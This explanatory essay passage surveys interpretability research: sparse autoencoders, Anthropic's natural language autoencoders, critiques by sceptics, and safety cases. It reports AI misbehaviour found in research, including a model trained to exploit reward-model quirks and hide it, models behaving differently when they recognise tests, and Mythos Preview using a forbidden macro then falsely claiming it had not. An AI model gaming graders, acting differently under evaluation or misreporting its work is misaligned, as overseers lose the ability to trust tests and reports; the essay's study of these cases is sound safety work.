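The team's other main example is its own work on sparse autoencoders, the tool used to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. For much of 2024 the team judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activity from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score was useful for. The team learned more when it tested them on practical tasks. It had expected a detector built from interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody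 had thought to look for. Neel Nanda also used case studies to explain the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after publishing the team's new approach.

A proxy task can test understanding as well as control. In one such task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. But a method can succeed at a proxy task and still fail at what the task is meant to test. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such statements but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

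### What "full human understanding" could mean

A commenter under the ambitious essay asked what its goal amounts to and tried out three meanings, each weaker than the last.

Complete understanding of an AI, in the strict sense, means that a particular person can answer any question about it without passing the question to another system. The commenter considers this unattainable because an AI absorbs much of the world's detail, more than any human could hold. The objection is surely right, as nobody fully understands a large encyclopedia in this sense either.

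The commenter thinks that a person could not give a perfect answer even with plenty of time and the ability to look up the relevant details for each question, because the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong.

How serious this objection is depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know a model's answer to one prompt can run the model. If she wants to know what a chip's adder does, she can ignore most of the chip, because she knows which wires reach the adder. But in the sparse models that Gao and colleagues studied, even the main components of a simple circuit had many connections that the circuit didn't use, and ordinary models are far more tangled. The objection is therefore strong for today's networks, but it doesn't rule out building a network with better separated parts.

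The weakest meaning requires the person's answers to be much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods, but not perfect. The commenter was once more hopeful about this, but now thinks it is hard in practice, partly because of "self-repair", in which some of a network's components compensate when researchers disable others.

In a made-up case, one component adds 4 points to the score of the right word, and a later component subtracts three quarters of whatever the earlier one added. Together they contribute 1 point. If a researcher disables the earlier component, the later one has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by only 1 point. She could easily conclude that the earlier component hardly matters, although it adds four times the drop she measured.

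The commenter also asks why anyone who has retreated this far should still call the project ambitious. The essay's tests suggest that a pragmatic researcher can stop when the task is done, while an ambitious one still has to account for whatever her explanation leaves out. Another commenter gives a practical reason to care about the difference. If developers repeatedly adjust a model until an interpretability tool stops flagging problems, they may end up with a model whose problems the tool can't detect. If they knew what caused the problems, they could fix them instead.

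The two camps disagree less about what to do. The commenter who proposed the three meanings likes most of the ambitious projects and thinks many are more likely to apply to very different future systems. The DeepMind team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but thinks most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere.

### Turning a model's activity into text

A method that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 is a good test of how useful output can be without an explanation of how it was produced. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses two language models that begin as copies of the model under study. The "verbalizer" receives an activation, a list of numbers representing the studied model's internal activity at one point, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.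 The "reconstructor" then estimates the numbers from this text alone.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training tries to make the average of |h − ĥ|² as small as possible. The score is

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

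This procedure doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing text that is true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and trained both models on its summaries first. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, since the verbalizer starts by imitating another model's guesses.

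The verbalizer's output can still be very useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's text mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The descriptions also passed some tests that involve changing the model's activity. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description so that it was about a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions revealed that it would earn a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty"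 in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. The edit didn't specify which numbers to choose, so the description had probably captured something the model was using. But this setting is fragile, and the result doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

The most demanding task was auditing a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. It had been trained on invented documents about 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model had then learned to exploit most of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents that could read the verbalizer's output found the cause of the misbehavior without seeing the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. But they didn't find significantly more of the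 individual quirks. The verbalizer also had an advantage because it began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained some information from the invented documents.

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the research paper is much more cautious. It reports that the verbalizer makes many false claims about the passage the model has just read, and that further training didn't reduce them. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general topic were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true.

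These checks work because anyone can compare the description with the passage, but nobody can check a claim about the model's reasoning against the reasoning itself. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the DeepMind team's approach, the method therefore fails both as a source of understanding and as a practical tool. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbalizer may make up the reasoning they want to monitor.

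Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same worry. They also point out that the method can't reveal which algorithm a model uses, and that it may miss information the model can't put into words. A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is true, because a false sentence about the right Korean dynasty may still help the reconstructor recover the right numbers by indicating the topic.

The critique is right that a single description is weak evidence of what the model computed. But calling the method a practical failure goes too far, because the Russian answers led to a specific prediction about the training data that turned out to be true. The method seems best for suggesting hypotheses that researchers can test in other ways.

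### The sceptics and their critics

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think that trying to explain AI models from their parts is probably a mistake. They argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't study molecule by molecule. They also doubt that anyone could explain terabytes of weights in about a paragraph. If someone could, they add, we might not have needed such a large model.

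But as with the refused loan, a single question about a model may have a short answer even when the whole model has no short description. The sceptics' point about rare cases is harder to rebut. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and an explanation that leaves these out may miss the failures that matter most.

They also point to a poor track record. One method highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly most affect a network's output, but a 2020 study found that the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-weight model used for one task, but their explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers were confused again by 2024–2025,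 after early successes with artificially simple models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or weakening those patterns. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 was a successful use of this kind of approach, so the sceptics and the pragmatists have much in common. But adjusting a broad pattern doesn't reveal what a model does in rare cases either.

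They were responding partly to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had written a month earlier that interpretability could become an "MRI for AI". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei says he would bet strongly on this happening within five to ten years, and gives Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027. The check-up he has in mind requires much less than fully revealing how a model works, though his essay sometimes describes that as the aim. Similarly, a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what each neuron does. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

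Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, responds more directly to sceptics in general in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because we built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the chip had all these advantages too. His better argument is that studying networks has already led to improvements, such as ways of representing word order that let models handle much longer texts.

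Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and propose that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The sceptics regard it as an assumption that any such process exists in a form humans can understand. The small circuits that researchers have explained support this assumption for some tasks, but they don't show how much of a large model can be understood in the same way.

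Potts concedes that interpretability had done little for safety by August 2025. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. The interpretability work on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 has since provided some of the missing practical successes.

### Ordinary use, new conditions and hidden failures

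For ordinary use, predictive understanding from testing may be enough. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small. So if testers see no harmful answers in 3,000 typical conversations, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

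That may be fine for a model that suggests recipes. But with ten million conversations a day, it would still allow almost 10,000 harmful answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model treats both the same way, but Sonnet 4.5 treated them differently.

In new conditions, old test results may not apply, so people need some idea of why the model behaves as it does. The insecure-code result showed that knowing a model's purpose and how to train it may not be enough. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that inspecting a model's fine details may not help much either, because the behaviour of a complex agent in its environment may be computationally irreducible. It proposes a coarser description instead, which could hold up in new conditions but would support only limited predictions. Details can sometimes help, though. Researchers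 used the bracket circuit in the sparse models to predict a mistake on long lists.

Ruling out hidden failures is much harder, because it requires knowing what the model will never do, whatever the situation. Complete understanding would be enough, and so would a proof that rules out the particular failure in question. Without either, people can only lower the probability that they have missed a problem.

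Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal, and that an audit finds such a goal 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the goal exists is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 per cent.

A second, equally good audit whose misses are unrelated to the first's would reduce the chance from 2.2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. If both audits miss the same goals, the chance stays at 2.2 per cent. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* makes a similar case for combining methods. It argues that any safeguard is unlikely to be fully reliable against a system much smarter than people, but that interpretability is still valuable because its errors may differ from those of ordinary tests.

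### Medicines and aircraft

People already rely on many things they don't fully understand. Psychiatrists have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century, but researchers still debate how it works. Doctors rely on functional understanding and careful monitoring. They know from trials that lithium helps many patients, and they check the level in the patient's blood because a harmful dose is not much larger than a useful one.

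Thalidomide shows how such reliance can fail. In the late 1950s companies sold it as a safe sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Nobody had properly tested what it would do to a developing baby, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

Aircraft engineers depend much more on knowing how parts interact. Regulators expect any catastrophic failure in a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Instead, they calculate the failure rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. No single engineer has to understand the whole aircraft, but someone has to know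 that the two systems are independent, because the calculation depends on it.

Both comparisons support relying on an AI without complete understanding, but neither carries over easily to AI. Lithium is chemically the same in a trial as in a patient's home, whereas developers often replace a language model within months and people use it for tasks that no trial included. Engineers can give an aircraft two separate systems, but two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. People also search for instructions that defeat a model's safeguards, so a failure that is very rare in ordinary use may become common once someone publishes them.

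The greatest difference between an AI system and a drug or a wing is that an AI system can behave differently because it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 did better on tests because it recognised them as tests. Repeating the same tests on such a model would make the estimate of its behaviour more precise but not more accurate.

### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write them. In a simple one for an AI model, the developer could argue that the model behaved well in tests and will behave the same way in use. Testers can establish that the model behaved well without understanding it, but they need some idea of why before they can assume it will keep doing so.

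Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview used natural language autoencoders to look for such reasons. One test gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning any suspicion that it was being tested, but the verbalizer's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Mythos Preview once used a macro (a shortcut in code) after being told not to, and added a line stating that it had used none. The verbalizer's output described that line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

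Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also searched many answers for signs of this awareness, checking 50 random points in each. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5 per cent of the answers, and in seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. On the blackmail test, however, the model voiced suspicion in more answers than the method flagged, perhaps because 50 points cover so little of a long answer.

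These claims are about particular behaviours, not the whole model. They can weaken a safety case more easily than they can support one. A credible sign that the model recognises a test is enough to cast doubt on the result, but finding no such sign at 50 points in an answer is weak evidence about the rest of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects anything, and plan to include it in future audits.

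If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would base his near-term assessments on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects such tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and people try harder to defeat them. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score suggests that some tests have already begun to fail.
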